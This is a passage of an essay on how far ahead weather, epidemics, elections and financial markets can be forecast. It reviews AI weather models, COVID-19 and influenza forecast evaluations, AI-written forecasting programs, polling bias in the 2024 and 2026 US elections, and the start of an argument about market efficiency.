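Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained AI models to reconstruct earlier weather from later weather. One model stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Such reconstruction should have been practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase information about the past and errors grow explosively when a physics-based model runs in reverse. Such models can evidently predict large-scale patterns without reproducing the physics that is supposed to limit prediction.

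Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four newer AI models that generate whole ensembles. At large scales, the differences between ensemble members grew realistically. The clearest failure was in NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning. Its ensemble members began with unusually small differences at scales of about 400 kilometres, and these did not show the expected rapid growth. In the other three models, differences at that scale were already near their maximum at the start, so the test could reveal little about how they grow. These results come from only one starting date.

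These findings weaken the case for a month-long intrinsic horizon, because a search inside GraphCast is never exposed to the fast-growing errors that would make it fail. Some of the case remains, since the real weather of 2020 included every thunderstorm and gust, and GraphCast's forecasts still matched its large-scale pattern for weeks. A stronger test would run the adjusted starting states through a physics-based model that simulates thunderstorms. If those forecasts also stayed accurate well beyond two weeks, the usual estimate of the intrinsic horizon would be too low. If they failed early, the 33 days would mostly reflect quirks of GraphCast.

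Failing to reproduce the butterfly effect may even help AI models in practical forecasting. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that these models learn the average influence of small motions on large ones without reproducing the small motions' rapid error growth.

### Where AI forecasts stand

AI models now beat the best physics-based models on many standard measures up to about ten days ahead. Chen and colleagues report that the AI models, once trained, also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Forecasters would once have needed decades of hardware progress to speed up forecasts that much.

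Few meteorologists expected that anyone could forecast the weather skillfully from past data alone. Lorenz was among the doubters, and one estimate put the archive needed at about 10³⁰ years. Present models use about 40 years of data. The estimate was far too high because better methods can extract more from the data, which is a good reason for caution about other claims that forecasters have reached a limit.

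The short archive of weather observations may still limit further gains. It grows by only one year of data each year, so it cannot keep expanding in proportion to model size, though simulated weather might help. AI models also tend to miss extremes that exceed those in their training data, and they often misrepresent small features. Their practical horizon, 9.3 days for Pangu-Weather's best version, is close to that of the older models.

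In 2025, Google DeepMind announced a partnership with the National Hurricane Center to evaluate an experimental AI model that predicts the paths and strength of hurricanes.

### What the next days would cost

The practical horizon for day-to-day weather forecasts is still about ten days. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reducing current errors in the starting conditions by about 20% would add one more day. At the past pace, gaining the three to five days that remain before their intrinsic limit would take 30 to 50 years. If each day again needed a hundredfold increase in computing power, the total increase would be between a millionfold and ten-billionfold. But a new method can achieve the same accuracy with far less computation, as the success of AI models shows.

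Better observations may improve future forecasts more than their share of past progress suggests. Each global forecast uses only 5–10% of the available satellite data, though Bauer and colleagues say this fraction holds most of the useful information. They consider the lack of tropical wind measurements a more serious gap. In February 2014, a six-day forecast for Europe went badly wrong, and they traced much of the error to the eastern tropical Pacific, where wind observations were scarce. When they reran the forecast and kept that region close to its observed state, about half the error over Europe disappeared. Greater intelligence could help find such weak points and decide what to measure next.

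The room for improvement at a fixed lead time also looks substantial. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, cutting the initial error to a tenth of today's delayed later error growth by three to four days. If the same delay applied to NOAA's temperature forecasts, a seven-day forecast would be as good as a three- or four-day forecast is now. Its average error would fall from 5.0 degrees to between 3.0 and 3.4, a reduction of roughly 30 to 40 percent. This is a rough estimate because the experiments assumed a perfect model, while the temperature figures include NOAA's model errors.

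Forecasters can predict further ahead when they give up detail. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at about a month for large-scale weather patterns and about a season for unusual patterns in the global circulation. Forecasters can already predict the sea temperatures linked to El Niño three to four months ahead. None of these estimates, including the 33-day hindcasts, gives any reason to think forecasters could predict whether it will rain in a particular city on a particular day two months ahead.

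## Epidemics: why accuracy falls within weeks

Weather forecasters know the equations of the atmosphere and observe most of it every day. Epidemic forecasters have no comparable equations for how people will behave and see only the infections that someone tests for and reports, often a week or more late. Most of their forecasts reach one to four weeks ahead.

### How an error in the growth rate spreads

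While a disease is spreading freely, the number of new cases per day after t days is roughly

N0·exp(gt),

where N0 is today's number and g is the growth rate per day. At a growth rate of 0.10, cases double about every seven days. An error in N0 does limited harm, because a count that is 10% too low today makes the forecast 10% too low at every later date. An error in g compounds. If the estimate of g is off by e, the forecast after t days is off by a factor of exp(et).

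Errors in g are hard to avoid. If a forecaster estimates the growth rate from two successive weekly counts, each off by about 10% for unrelated reasons, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.02 per day. After 28 days, that error puts the forecast off by a factor of 1.75, so if the forecast is 1,000 cases, the actual number could be anything from 570 to 1,750.

| Error in the growth rate (per day) | After 7 days | After 14 days | After 28 days | After 56 days |
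|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.75 | 3.06 |
| 0.01 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.75 |
| 0.005 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.32 |

Halving the error in the measured growth rate doubles the lead time of an epidemic forecast, whereas halving the initial error in a chaotic system adds only a fixed number of days. Better measurement would therefore extend epidemic forecasts a great deal if growth rates stayed constant, but they change. If g is exactly 0.10 today and then falls by 0.002 each day as people become more careful, cases after 28 days will be less than half the number forecast from a perfect measurement of today's growth.

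### Why peaks are hard to date

An epidemic also slows as fewer people are left to infect. In the simplest models, infections peak when each infected person passes the disease to one other person on average. If each infected person would infect two others when nobody is immune, the peak comes when half the population has caught the disease.

To predict when that peak will come, forecasters need to know how many people are still susceptible, but case counts are a poor guide to this. Suppose recorded cases add up to 2% of the population. If surveillance detects one infection in ten, 20% of people have had the disease and the growth rate has already fallen by 40%. If it detects one in two, only 4% have had it and the growth rate has fallen by 8%. Forecasters can't distinguish these cases by the growth rate alone, because a 40% fall could also mean that people have started to avoid one another.

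Behavior is the hardest part to forecast, because people respond both to the epidemic and to forecasts of it. Unlike a weather forecast, an epidemic forecast can therefore change the outcome it predicts. For example, a warning that hospitals will overflow may persuade enough people to stay at home that the hospitals cope, which makes the forecast look wrong even though it was useful.

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) asked in *Predictability* whether anyone can date an epidemic's peak and end precisely while case numbers are still growing. Their abstract begins "No, they can't." They used a model in which uninfected people enter confinement at a rate q per day and leave it at a rate p. After confinement has had time to work, the growth rate settles at

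b·p/(p + q) − m,

where b is the rate at which an infectious person infects others without confinement, and m is the rate at which infectious people recover or die. With settings typical of their fit to Spain's first COVID-19 wave (b = 0.425, p = 0.007, q = 0.062 and m = 0.021), the result is 0.022 per day, so cases keep doubling about once a month. If only 0.3% of confined people left each day instead of 0.7%, the result would be slightly negative and the epidemic would die out. Early in a lockdown the two cases look much alike, since the curve of cases bends downwards in both.

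Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the lockdown. It matched the past well but gave only a 26% chance that the measures then in force would produce a peak. Cases peaked around 18 April, but the government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the peak doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Even with data from three weeks after the peak, the model's estimate of when active cases would drop below 1,000 spanned about three months.

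The researchers then repeated the exercise on artificial data with no gaps or errors. The forecasts still diverged widely, and the researchers concluded that bad data is not the cause. That goes a little too far, because the model is not chaotic, and someone who knew that the model and the data were both exact could solve for the model's settings and forecast perfectly. The forecasts diverged because the statistical method allowed for errors, as any method for real epidemics must. The experiment shows that small errors are enough to ruin a forecast of the peak, which is a severe practical limit but not an intrinsic one.

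### What long records reveal

Scarpino and Petri (2017), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, looked for limits on prediction without assuming any model of how diseases spread. They measured how often the same patterns of rises and falls recur. Three successive weekly counts, for example, can come in six orders, from steadily rising to steadily falling. Predictability is 0 if all six are equally common, as in random noise, and 1 if only one ever occurs. A record split evenly between steady rises and steady falls would score 0.61.

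They applied this to more than 25 years of weekly state-level US data on nine diseases, including influenza, measles, polio and gonorrhea. Predictability fell for every disease as the stretch of data got longer, but most of the diseases were still fairly predictable over a single outbreak. *EpiFlow* (2026) uses the same measure to decide how much wastewater and hospital data to feed a forecasting model, and reports that predictability drops significantly beyond 10 to 16 weeks.

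Scarpino and Petri attribute the decline in predictability mainly to changes in the epidemic process itself. In the measles records, the pattern of cases shifted and became less predictable after vaccination began, so older data became a worse guide. But their simulated epidemics also became less predictable over longer stretches, even though the simulation's rules stayed the same. Some of the decline may occur because long records include quiet periods and turning points as well as steady growth.

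The measure also ignores the size of each rise or fall, and the length of a record is not the same as the lead time of a forecast. It is some evidence that forecasting within an outbreak is feasible, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many beds to prepare.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The best record of actual forecasts comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up with a university laboratory in April 2020. Each week, teams submitted forecasts in a standard format, and the Hub combined them into an ensemble forecast.

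*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths in 55 places over 79 weeks. It used the weighted interval score, which penalizes wide ranges and ranges that miss the outcome, so lower scores are better. The baseline model assumed deaths would stay at the latest week's level, with a margin of error based on past changes.

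The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline. The best individual model had 37% less, but no one could have known in advance which model that would be. The ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model, yet it was the only one to beat the baseline in every location. Ten of the 28 models, counting the baseline, did no better than the baseline.

Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Two teams also forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their error at that range was 2.9 to 4 times their one-week error. But the forecasts' advantage over the baseline grew with lead time, at least up to four weeks.

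| Lead time | Baseline's error | Lowest error of any model | Reduction | Models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 35.8 | 24.9 | 30% | 11 |
| 4 weeks | 70.1 | 39.9 | 43% | 19 |

The models' accuracy fell, but their skill rose because a forecast of no change lost accuracy even faster. So by the usual definition, forecasts of deaths had not reached their predictability horizon at four weeks.

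Part of this success came from the delay between infection and death. Many of the people who will die of COVID-19 in the next few weeks have already caught it, and some already appear in the case counts. New cases are harder to forecast because no standard surveillance data gives early warning of them.

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* and found much worse results. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at the state level. While cases were rising in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, ranges that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time did so less than half the time. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead ranges contained the outcome less than half the time.

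The forecasts failed when people needed them most. Teams generally predicted too few cases while numbers were rising and too many while they were falling, and they predicted further increases most often when cases were about to peak. The baseline, which never predicts change, beat most teams during rises and falls because its ranges were wider. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, reported cases fell outside the 95% range in most places at every lead time.

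### Different models, similar results

The record for influenza is longer. CDC has run a forecasting challenge called FluSight since the 2013–14 season, and *A Decade of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention′s FluSight* examines ten seasons of it. Some teams used mechanistic models, which simulate how infection passes between people. Others used statistical models, which extrapolate patterns in past data, or machine learning. No type was consistently best, but CDC's ensemble ranked among the top forecasts every year.

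Accuracy tended to rise with the number of years a team had taken part, although the relationship was statistically significant in only four seasons. Practice may help, or weaker teams may drop out. One team's experience supports the first explanation. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes Influpaint, which forecasts the rest of a flu season much as image software fills in a missing part of a picture. It ranked ninth of 17 models in 2022–23. After improvements to its method and training data, it ranked first of 36 in 2024–25 on average error, but eleventh on error relative to a baseline.

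These results suggest that changing the type of model improves forecasts only a little. Averaging across models helps more, mainly because their errors partly cancel and the combined range is less likely to be too narrow. Averaging cannot correct an error that all the models share, such as predicting that a rise will continue past its peak.

### Earlier and better data

US surveillance runs one to two weeks behind events, according to *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026). A ten-day delay turns a four-week forecast into a 38-day extrapolation. If the estimated growth rate is off by 0.02 per day, the forecast is then off by a factor of 2.14, compared with 1.75 without the delay. Garrido-Garcia and colleagues try to make up for the delay by adding Google search trends to conventional data.

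Adding more kinds of data has not reliably improved forecasts. Cramer and colleagues singled out seven individual models as the best at forecasting COVID-19 deaths. Four of them used data beyond counts of cases, hospitalizations and deaths, such as records of people's movements, and three did not. The models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the extra data helped. Lopez and colleagues report that earlier attempts to estimate cases by combining wastewater measurements with clinical data had mixed results, but that data from internet searches, medical claims and online surveys brought modest gains.

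Data on new variants may be worth more, because it can reveal a turning point in advance. Suppose 95% of cases come from an old variant shrinking by 3% a day and 5% from a new one growing by 7% a day. Total cases are falling by about 2.5% a day, and someone who sees only the total would expect them to drop to 35% of today's level in six weeks. Someone who can tell the variants apart would expect the total to start rising after three weeks and to be about 20% above today's level after six.

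*Incorporating variant frequencies data into short-term forecasting for COVID-19 cases and deaths* tested a machine-learning model that used variant data along with movement, survey and climate data. The model beat the CDC ensemble over one year, especially three and four weeks ahead, where the example suggests that variant data should help most. But the researchers made the comparison after the fact, and such tests can be misleading.

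### What a hardness proof limits

Extra computing power has helped epidemic forecasts much less visibly than weather forecasts. One theoretical result might suggest that computation is still the main obstacle. *Finding an individual's probability of infection in an SIR network is NP-hard* (2010) shows that calculating the exact chance that a particular person becomes infected is NP-hard, even when the network of contacts and the probability of infection passing along each link are known. "NP-hard" means that a fast method for every such network would also provide fast methods for a huge family of other problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

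Calculating the exact probability that a particular person becomes infected is difficult because there are so many possible outcomes. Each link either transmits the infection or doesn't, so a network with 300 links has 2³⁰⁰ outcomes, or about 10⁹⁰. But a forecaster can estimate the probability by simulating the epidemic 10,000 times and counting how often the person becomes infected. The estimate will typically be within half a percentage point of the true figure, however large the network is. Very small probabilities take many more runs to estimate accurately.

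Unless a conjecture that most computer scientists accept is false, the proof therefore rules out a fast method that gives exact answers for every network, but not one that gives good approximate forecasts. The paper also lists related NP-hard problems, such as choosing the best people to vaccinate when doses are scarce. Planners can often settle for a good approximate answer there too.

In practice, no one knows the full network. *Algorithms Using Local Graph Features to Predict Epidemics* (2021) notes that it is unclear even which type of network model to use, or how much a slight error in the model would change the predictions. A superhuman intelligence with unlimited computing power would still need to find out who meets whom.

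### Forecasting programs written by AI

AI can also use computing power to search for better models. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) introduced a Google system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model writes a forecasting program, the system scores it on past data, and a search procedure decides which versions to develop further. The researchers reported that 14 of the resulting models beat the CDC ensemble at forecasting COVID-19 hospitalizations. In the main comparison, covering the 2024–25 season, ERA's average error was 25.9, 11% lower than the ensemble's 29.1.

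Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced most of that lead to an unfair advantage. Hospitals often correct their figures, and ERA's test used the corrected ones, while the CDC ensemble had worked in real time with the originals. Bracher and Funk grouped the forecasts by how much the latest available count later changed.

| Later change in the latest count | Share of forecasts | ERA's error compared with the ensemble's |
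|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | the same |
| 1–5% | 21% | 8% lower |
| 5–10% | 20% | 5% lower |
| 10–25% | 22% | 10% lower |
| Over 25% | 18% | 31% lower |

Nine of the 1,430 state-week combinations accounted for a fifth of ERA's lead. Bracher and Funk attribute virtually all of the lead to the corrections. ERA may have had some real advantage, since it still led by 5–8% where the latest count barely changed, but earlier counts may have changed too.

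The mistake also gives a rough estimate of how much forecasts improve with cleaner data. If ERA and the ensemble were otherwise about equally good, knowing the corrected figures in advance cut the error by around 11% overall and by nearly a third where the corrections were largest.

The 2025–26 season provided a fairer test, because Google submitted forecasts every week before anyone knew the outcomes. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that an ensemble of AI-written models consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV (a common respiratory virus). In April, Google Research (2026) reported that its forecasts were at or near the top of the public rankings for influenza and COVID-19, and Bracher and Funk later wrote that the system had come first for all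 three diseases. They see no conflict with their criticism, because Google had substantially revised the method and relative performance varies a lot from season to season.

This is a success for AI because the system did the work of expert modeling teams and handled RSV despite having little past data. It could soon provide good forecasts for diseases and places that no team has time to model. But it was tested at the same short lead times as the other forecasts, up to four weeks, so the result is little evidence about whether AI can forecast further ahead.

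Other researchers have language models make the forecasts themselves. In *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models*, Du presents PandemicLLM, which treats forecasting as reasoning about text, so it can use information that is hard to express as numbers, such as the details of a new public health policy. This might help with changes in behavior, which most models ignore. Only seven of the 28 models of COVID-19 deaths explicitly assumed that behavior would change during the forecast period.

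### The present horizon and the headroom

How far ahead epidemic forecasts are useful depends on what is being forecast. Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths are useful at least four weeks ahead, but forecasts of new cases have failed within a week during surges. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) gave state forecasts for only the current week and the next two.

Some features of an ordinary winter are predictable months ahead, mostly because they recur. In August 2025, CDC expected the combined peak in hospitalizations for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV to be within 20% of the previous winter's. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* confirms that it was, at 16.6 per 100,000 people against 19.5. However, the COVID-19 peak was less than half the previous winter's, though CDC had expected it to be similar or higher, and RSV peaked in late February instead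 of December or January. CDC's model gave a central estimate of 10 January for the COVID-19 peak, which was close to the actual peak in the week ending 3 January. Repeating the previous winter's date, the week ending 4 January, would have been even closer.

The evidence suggests that, for forecasts up to four weeks ahead, current methods already achieve nearly all the accuracy that present data allow. Very different models perform similarly, and an AI system that can write and test many more models has so far matched the best ensemble or beaten it by a modest margin. As with the predictions of children's lives, though, all the models may lack the same facts. Faster reporting, fewer corrections to the data and early detection of variants are clearer ways to improve forecasts.

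Chance limits how accurate forecasts can be for small populations. If a county expects 10 cases next week and infections occur independently, the actual number will typically differ from 10 by about 3, or 30%, even if the forecaster knows everyone's risk exactly. For a state that expects 1,000 cases, the typical difference is about 3%. Real outbreaks vary more than this because one person can infect many others at a single event. Lopez and colleagues found that most teams had less skill in smaller counties, where a forecast would be most useful for local decisions. For large populations, the minimum error due to chance is much smaller, and the main unknown is how far ahead anyone could foresee changes in behavior and in the virus. No one can simulate either well enough to measure the intrinsic horizon the way meteorologists do with twin experiments.

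## Elections: errors that larger samples do not remove

Final election polls miss a typical party's share of the vote by about two percentage points, and interviewing more people hardly reduces the error. This is true even though most voters have decided how to vote by the last week of a campaign and pollsters can ask them, which should make an election much easier to forecast than next week's infections.

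### Why polling saturates

A random sample rarely matches the electorate exactly, but this error shrinks as the sample grows. Polls also contain errors that more interviews don't reduce, such as a wrong guess about which respondents will turn out to vote. If p is a candidate's true share of the vote, n is the number of respondents and b is the bias shared by all polls of the election, the average squared error is roughly

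b² + p(1 − p)/n.

With 1,000 respondents and an evenly divided electorate, the sampling error is the square root of 0.25/1,000, or about 1.6 points. A shared bias of 2.5 points raises the total error to √(2.5² + 1.6²), or about 3.0 points. An unlimited sample would reduce the total only to 2.5 points, because it would remove the sampling error but not the bias.

The table applies this to a candidate with 52% support in a two-way race. The last two columns give the candidate's chance of winning, first with no bias and then with a typical bias of 2.5 points in an unknown direction.

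| Respondents | Sampling error | Total error | Chance of winning, no bias | Chance of winning, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 90% | 75% |
| 4,000 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 99% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.5 | over 99.9% | 78% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.5 | 100% | 79% |

Someone who averages ten polls of 1,000 people and ignores the bias they share would be almost certain of a victory that is only 78% likely. Halving that bias would cut the total error of a single 1,000-person poll to 2.0 points, lower than any number of extra interviews could bring it.

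Real polls fit this pattern. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level elections in the United States from 1998 to 2014. The polls' typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what most stated margins of error implied.

| | President | Senate | Governor |
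|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error of a poll | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Error expected from random sampling | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Average size of the shared bias | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Results inside the 95% range | 88% | 73% | 74% |

Pollsters share a bias because they miss the same hard-to-reach people and use similar rules to predict who will vote. Over the whole period the errors favored neither party, so pollsters could not have fixed them by always adding a few points to one side.

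Polling errors also exceed what random sampling would produce in other countries. *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2018) examined final-week polls from 220 national elections in 32 countries. The average error was 2.1 points from the 1940s through the 1970s and 2.0 after 2000. For polls with known sample sizes, random sampling alone would have produced an average error of 0.7 points, but the actual average was 1.8. *A Moving Target?*, which covers 794 British polls from 21 elections, found that much of the variation in error was between elections rather than between polls of the same election.

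Despite this flat record, polling methods may have improved as polling became harder. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note that the average response rate fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012, yet they found no consistent rise in bias.

### Accuracy at different distances from election day

Jennings and Wlezien also followed polls through the last 200 days of 286 campaigns. The average error was close to 4 points 150 to 200 days before the election, about 3 points 50 days before and just under 2 points the day before. At 200 days, the average error was 5.9 points in presidential elections but 3.3 in legislative ones, where voters settle on a choice earlier.

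Early polls can mislead because voters change their minds. Jimmy Carter led by about 30 points in the summer of 1976 and won by two. But Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polls taken a month before an election were about as accurate as polls taken a week before, so late changes of mind probably explain little of the error in late polls. Most of that error comes from measuring present opinion and predicting turnout. Waiting until the day before can remove most of the error in a weather forecast, but only slightly more than half of the error in a poll.

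To forecast elections months ahead, political scientists such as Michael Lewis-Beck, Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien have built models that use economic growth, the president's approval rating and similar "fundamentals". These models help most early in the election year, when many voters have not yet weighed the government's record. By the final weeks, the polls already reflect most of that information. The United States also held only 20 presidential elections from 1948 to 2024, so a model with several predictors to choose from can fit the results closely by luck.

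More accurate vote forecasts do not always make the winner easier to predict. If forecasts are typically off by 2 points, a forecaster can be 99% sure that a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote will win, but only 60% sure of one forecast to get 50.5%. American voters have become more loyal to their parties and their votes have become steadier, but presidential elections have also become closer.

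### Why election forecasters are hard to rank

Many forecasters use polls and fundamentals to estimate each side's chance of winning. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that there are too few elections to tell how good these estimates are. Grimmer wrote in The Independent (Uganda) that even under assumptions very favorable to forecasters, finding out could take decades, centuries or perhaps millennia.

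Suppose the favorite in every presidential election has a 70% chance of winning, and one forecaster always says 70% while a rival always says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score will be better by 0.01 on average, but in any one election it will be better by 0.07 if the favorite wins and worse by 0.13 if the favorite loses. It would take about 336 elections, or more than 1,300 years, for the expected lead to reach twice its typical random variation. If the true chance were 90% and the forecasters said 90% and 60%, it would still take 16 elections, or 64 years.

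Polling errors in different states tend to go the same way, so counting each state as a separate test helps less than it seems to. If the errors in 35 races had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average would be about as informative as the average of the errors in two independent races.

Forecasters' record of picking election winners can't show that they have reached a limit on accuracy, or that a new method has surpassed one. An AI forecaster could be substantially better than the best human without calling more winners correctly over five presidential elections. Errors in forecast vote shares are better evidence, because they measure how far off each forecast was and cover hundreds of elections. They show clearly that larger samples no longer improve accuracy, but not how much a better method could.

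### Polls and markets in 2024 and 2026

In 2024, polls underestimated Donald Trump's support for the third presidential election in a row. *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026) cites a review by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which found that presidential polls had improved since 2020 but were still biased toward Democrats on average. Prediction markets pointed to a Trump victory, and Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) credits this with making them prominent. But one correct call is weak evidence that markets forecast better than polls. If the polls had implied a 50% chance of a Trump victory and the markets 60%, his win would have been only 1.2 times as likely under the markets' forecast as under the polls'.

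In the November 2026 congressional elections, the polls missed in the other direction. Democrats won both chambers, as the polls had suggested, but the polls underestimated their margins. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Morris (2026) reports that national polls put Democrats about 9 points ahead in the House vote and that they were on course to win it by about 14. Across all the races he examined, Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 in either direction since 1998. These figures measure error in the lead between two parties, which is about twice as large as error in one party's share.

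Efforts to fix the earlier misses may have contributed to this one. Many pollsters now adjust their samples so that respondents' reported votes in the last election match the actual result. Suppose 1,000 respondents split equally between Trump and Harris in 2024, and ten of the Trump voters have since switched to the Democrats. If no one else switches, the Democrats lead by 510 to 490. But if those ten people now say that they voted for Harris, the pollster sees 510 Harris voters and 490 Trump voters and adjusts both groups back to 500, which erases the Democratic lead. Before the election, Nuttycombe and Foley estimated in *Total Recall Bias* that such misreporting was lowering Democrats' numbers by one or two points in typical national polls.

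Morris blames most of the miss on pollsters' models of who would vote, especially those that relied heavily on past voting. In his own September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favored Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result, but his final published poll had Democrats ahead by 12. His data contained the information needed for a closer estimate, although no one could be sure beforehand that asking people whether they would vote would work better than a model.

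Some pollsters did much better than others. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five of them in the closest Senate races. The New York Times/Siena poll missed the lead by an average of 2.1 points over six races, AtlasIntel by 2.4 over six and Emerson by 7.2 over four. An unbiased random poll of 1,000 people would miss the lead by about 2.5 points on average, so the top two had almost no visible bias. But when the large misses all go the same way, any pollster whose methods happen to lean the other way will look skilled.

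AtlasIntel also stood out in 2024, when the polls erred in the opposite direction, according to *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026). That makes its record more impressive, but luck remains possible, because among 20 equally good pollsters, about one would finish in the top quarter twice in a row by chance.

The probability forecasts are harder to judge. Morris, who also runs the forecasting site FiftyPlusOne, graded his own model against its rivals in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*. The table shows some of the final forecast probabilities of a Democratic majority.

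| Forecaster | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket (prediction market) | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi (prediction market) | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | 92–93% | about 50% |

FiftyPlusOne had the best Brier score for control of the House, but only because its forecast was the most confident. If the true chance had been 90%, the 98% forecast would still have scored best 90% of the time. Morris also says his forecasts of who would control each chamber beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from the start of August. But every day's forecasts were scored against the same two outcomes, so the 95 days are far from 95 separate tests.

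The Senate column does give some evidence that forecasts could improve. The Economist and Silver Bulletin could use much the same public polls but were 32 points apart, so at least one was 16 points or more from the best estimate those polls allowed, though we can't tell from the result which one.

Traders on Kalshi staked more than $2.5 billion on elections during the 2026 cycle, up from $1.3 billion in 2024. The extra money seems to have improved accuracy little until late in the campaign. A New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) found that for most of the race the markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators. They did better as election day approached and the polls became stale.

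### Chatbots and simulated respondents

AI forecasts of the 2026 elections also depended heavily on polls. For *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, the blogger Wheeler (2026) asked ten chatbots two weeks before the vote who would win. When they could consult polls, betting markets and Wheeler's own model, all ten correctly predicted that Democrats would win both chambers. Without the polls, six predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate. This was an informal test with one answer per chatbot, but it suggests that general political knowledge was a poor substitute for polls.

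Some researchers and companies poll language models instead of voters. They give a model a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who voted for Trump in 2024, and ask how that person would vote. They repeat this with thousands of descriptions that together match the population to produce a simulated poll.

Simulated respondents cost almost nothing, so a survey can use a very large number of them. But this removes only the sampling error, which is already small in a good polling average. The remaining bias depends on how accurately the model reproduces the current opinions of the people it simulates, and a model trained mostly on older text may not reflect recent changes in opinion. If its data include current polls, it may repeat their shared bias. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists synthetic AI surveys and fake respondents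 among the problems facing pollsters.

The method could be more useful for small groups. A poll of 1,000 people might include only 20 young rural voters, which gives a sampling error of 11 points for that group. A simulated estimate that is typically off by 5 points would be an improvement. Pollsters would still need real interviews to find out whether the model was off by 5 points or 15.

### What better methods could still gain

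Polls are informative at least six months before an election, though their errors then are about twice as large as on the eve of the vote. Interviewing more people improves accuracy little once a polling average includes several thousand. Polls become more accurate as the election approaches, but the gains are small in about the last month.

On the eve of an election, forecasts could in principle be much more accurate. In the earlier example, removing the shared bias from an average of ten polls would cut its typical error from 2.5 points to 0.5. Voters already know most of the missing information, so the error comes from ignorance rather than from chance or a chaotic process. Pollsters can't collect all of that information because many people won't answer surveys and some don't know whether they will vote.

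It is less clear how much of that bias a more intelligent analyst could remove using the same interviews. Some of the 2026 miss may have been predictable. Morris had warned in September that polls might be underestimating Democrats, and Nuttycombe and Foley had identified a cause and estimated its size. Polls had also understated Democrats in New Jersey and Virginia a year earlier (Draeger 2025, *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday*). But other analysts expected the polls to underestimate Republicans again, and because there were only two possible directions, one group was bound to be right. Even Nuttycombe and Foley's higher estimate of two points would explain less than half of the five-point national miss.

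## Financial markets: predictability that competition removes

Like an epidemic forecast, a share price forecast can change the outcome it predicts, because people trade on it. Suppose investors learn that a share selling for $100 will be worth $110 next week. They will buy it today until it costs nearly $110, which leaves little of the rise to predict. Anyone who looked only at the following week's price change would conclude that the price was unpredictable, even though the investors were right about the share's value.

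Unlike the weather, a market price already reflects the forecasts of everyone who has traded, so a trader can beat it only by knowing something the others don't or by acting on information sooner. Price changes can therefore be hard to predict even when traders forecast well. If every trader became twice as good at forecasting company profits, prices would become more accurate, but price changes might be no easier to predict than before.

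Competition tends to remove predictable profits that require no extra risk, but not returns that compensate investors for risk. For example, shares have earned more than government bills on average. This difference is widely known, but it persists because shares can lose half their value in a bad year and investors want to be paid for taking that risk.

### Why prices must stay slightly wrong

Grossman and Stiglitz concluded in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices have to stay wrong by just enough for traders to recover what they spend on research. If prices reflected all available information, no one would have a reason to pay for research. But if no one did research, prices would contain no information, and the first person to do some would profit.

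In their model, a share's future payoff has two parts, one that anyone can learn by paying a cost c and one that no one can learn. Traders who don't pay can still learn something from the price, because informed traders bid it up when their news is good. But the price also moves when the supply of shares changes for unrelated reasons, so they can infer the news only imperfectly.

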